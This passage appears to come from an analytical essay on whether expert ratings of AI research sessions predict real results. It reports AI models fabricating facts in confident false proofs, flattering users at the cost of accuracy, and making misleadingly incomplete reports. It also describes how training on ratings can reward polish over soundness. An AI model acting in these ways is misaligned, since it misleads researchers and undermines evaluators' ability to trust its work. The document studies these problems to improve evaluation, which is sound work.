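| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns certain genes up | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
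| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | Puts 61% of pairs of patients in the right order | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judge KOSMOS's CDO1 claim to be well supported, its twelve-gene claim uncertain and its DNA-repair claim false. They call the twelve-gene claim uncertain because 37% of random gene sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as strongly. KOSMOS had presented the DNA-repair claim as an interesting discovery, and Nusrat and Nusrat warn that the system's articulate explanations can hide a lack of evidence.

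Both of the clearer verdicts are too strong. The first test used only four cell lines. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The test could not have confirmed the claim at the usual 5% level, so "unsupported" is fairer than "false". The verdict on CDO1 is too favorable. Out of 10,000 random genes, 39 did as well as CDO1, and KOSMOS had analyzed the same data before it proposed the gene. A system that searched those data for strong correlations would probably find one. CDO1 needs a test on new data, and a high rating for the explanation could not replace that test.

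### Polished arguments that are wrong

Experts who check a proof closely do catch errors in polished writing. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) was to prove a partly false theorem about networks. Several AI models "proved" it with invented facts, and the human graders gave such answers little or no credit. Human graders for *IMProofBench* (2025) found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the solutions. The models almost never declined to answer, even when they could produce only a convincing but incorrect proof.

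Such studies cannot count the errors that graders missed, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes some that earlier checks had missed. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the repaired proof.

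An expert who rates a whole session has less time for each argument than a referee does, and is more likely to rely on how the argument sounds. In the study by Wen and colleagues, mathematical complexity often misled the researchers when the more complex of two ideas had done worse.

Ordinary readers are easier to impress. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,702 comparisons of debaters from crowd workers, who ranked AI models highest. The models ranked much lower when the same debates were scored by formal rules of argument. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people were about 14.5% worse at identifying fallacies in arguments that AI models had reworded to appeal to emotion. Neither study used scientific arguments, so the effect on experts who rate research could be much smaller.

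True but misleading statements are a particular problem for the item on accurate reporting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labeled, with a kappa of 0.36. An AI might report truthfully that it found no counterexample without mentioning how few cases it checked. Raters may disagree about whether that deserves a low score.

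### Flattering assistants

Flattery can raise ratings even when it makes the advice worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in personal relationships. Participants rated the quality of responses about 9% higher when the AI took their side, and they trusted that AI more. In the debugging study by Bo and colleagues, students found the flattering chatbot as helpful as the other chatbot, and 71% noticed no difference between them, although the other had helped them far more. The developers in METR's first trial also didn't notice that AI had slowed them down.

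More flattery can lower an AI's ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. They found the AI less useful and less enjoyable when it flattered them more than usual. Ordinary AI advice gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, but it still made answers somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

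Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these findings. They gave one model different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly disagreed. An "objective" version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6% and the most flattering version with 8.7%. In separate discussions of public policy with 200 people, the objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary version 4.41. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. People therefore seem to like about as much agreement as today's models provide, and to rate an AI lower when it agrees less. The objective version may also have seemed cold, so its low ratings do not prove that people dislike being corrected.

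In all these studies, the person who was flattered gave the rating. An expert who reads the session record later is probably harder to sway. Research assistants rated Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts for flattery, and their ratings correlated strongly with an AI model's, which suggests that outsiders can recognize flattery. Evaluators should therefore prefer outside raters to the researchers who took part, though nobody seems to have tested whether flattery in a record also raises an outsider's score for the research.

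### When developers train models on the ratings

A rating that predicts results today may stop doing so once developers train models to raise it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Bo and colleagues recount that the company blamed a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the signal that had kept flattery in check.

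Suppose experts score sessions out of 10, with up to 5 points reflecting soundness and up to 5 reflecting polish, but don't know that polish affects their scores. One AI gets 4 for soundness and 3 for polish, for a total of 7. A developer trains a second AI on such ratings, and because polish is easier to improve, it gets 3.5 for soundness and 5 for polish, for a total of 8.5. The experts now prefer the less sound AI. If soundness and polish had varied about equally in older sessions, a score of 8.5 would usually have meant about 4.25 for soundness, so past evidence about what the score means no longer applies.

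Ratings could still put the second AI's own sessions in the right order. If they all get 5 for polish, they differ only in soundness. But the comparison between the two AIs fails, and someone choosing a research partner needs that comparison. A developer can also cause this failure without seeing the experts' ratings, by training on other people's preferences for the same polish.

Training on predicted results would be safer than training on ratings, but it could still reward the wrong features. Wen and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs of ideas. It then chose the better idea in 77% of new pairs, and they suggest using it to train AI systems that generate ideas. They also tested it for 289 possible biases, such as a preference for ideas aimed at a specific field. On average, it was right on 81% of pairs when the bias would favor the better idea, and on 69% when it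 would favor the worse one. An idea generator trained on this model's predictions could learn to add the features it favors without improving the ideas.

Evaluators can slow this down by withholding their raters' scores and some of their rubric items from developers. They also need to recheck the ratings against results for each new generation of models, because a validity study covers only the models it tested.

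### A study that could settle the question

Evaluators could test whether high ratings predict good research by having experts rate many sessions on open problems, then comparing those ratings with grades given once solutions are known. They might recruit five researchers for each of 40 problems and record each researcher working with an AI for a day, for a total of 200 sessions. Within weeks, three experts would rate each session without knowing which AI took part, and the evaluators would lock the ratings. As solutions appeared, other specialists who had not seen the ratings would grade each session on what the researcher and AI had got right.

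An easy problem can make a session look good and also lead to a good result. Comparing several sessions on the same problem removes that effect. The graders would need a separate result for each session, such as whether its main approach worked, because all five sessions on a problem share the same eventual solution. Including some problems whose solutions are withheld would provide early results.

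To measure the effect of polish, evaluators could randomly assign experts to rate either the original record or a plain version without compliments or confident phrasing. Si and colleagues similarly rewrote the proposals in one style, and one of them checked that every human proposal kept its content. If ratings of the plain version predicted results better, polish had been misleading the experts. Evaluators could also instruct the AI to challenge the researcher in a random half of the sessions, to test whether that part of good collaboration improves results.

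Evaluators could pay researchers to pursue the main suggestion from every session, so that low-rated ideas get the same chance as high-rated ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, each participant received $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, for a total of about $114,000 for 43 ideas. At that rate, 200 suggestions would cost about $530,000. That would pay for roughly 100 hours of work on each suggestion, and many suggestions on open problems would still have no clear result by then.

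A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of a little over 0.2 between ratings and results. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the better-rated of two sessions would have the better result only about 60% of the time. Ratings that accurate would help a laboratory decide which of 200 sessions to pursue first, but they would be a poor basis for choosing between two AIs after a few sessions with each.
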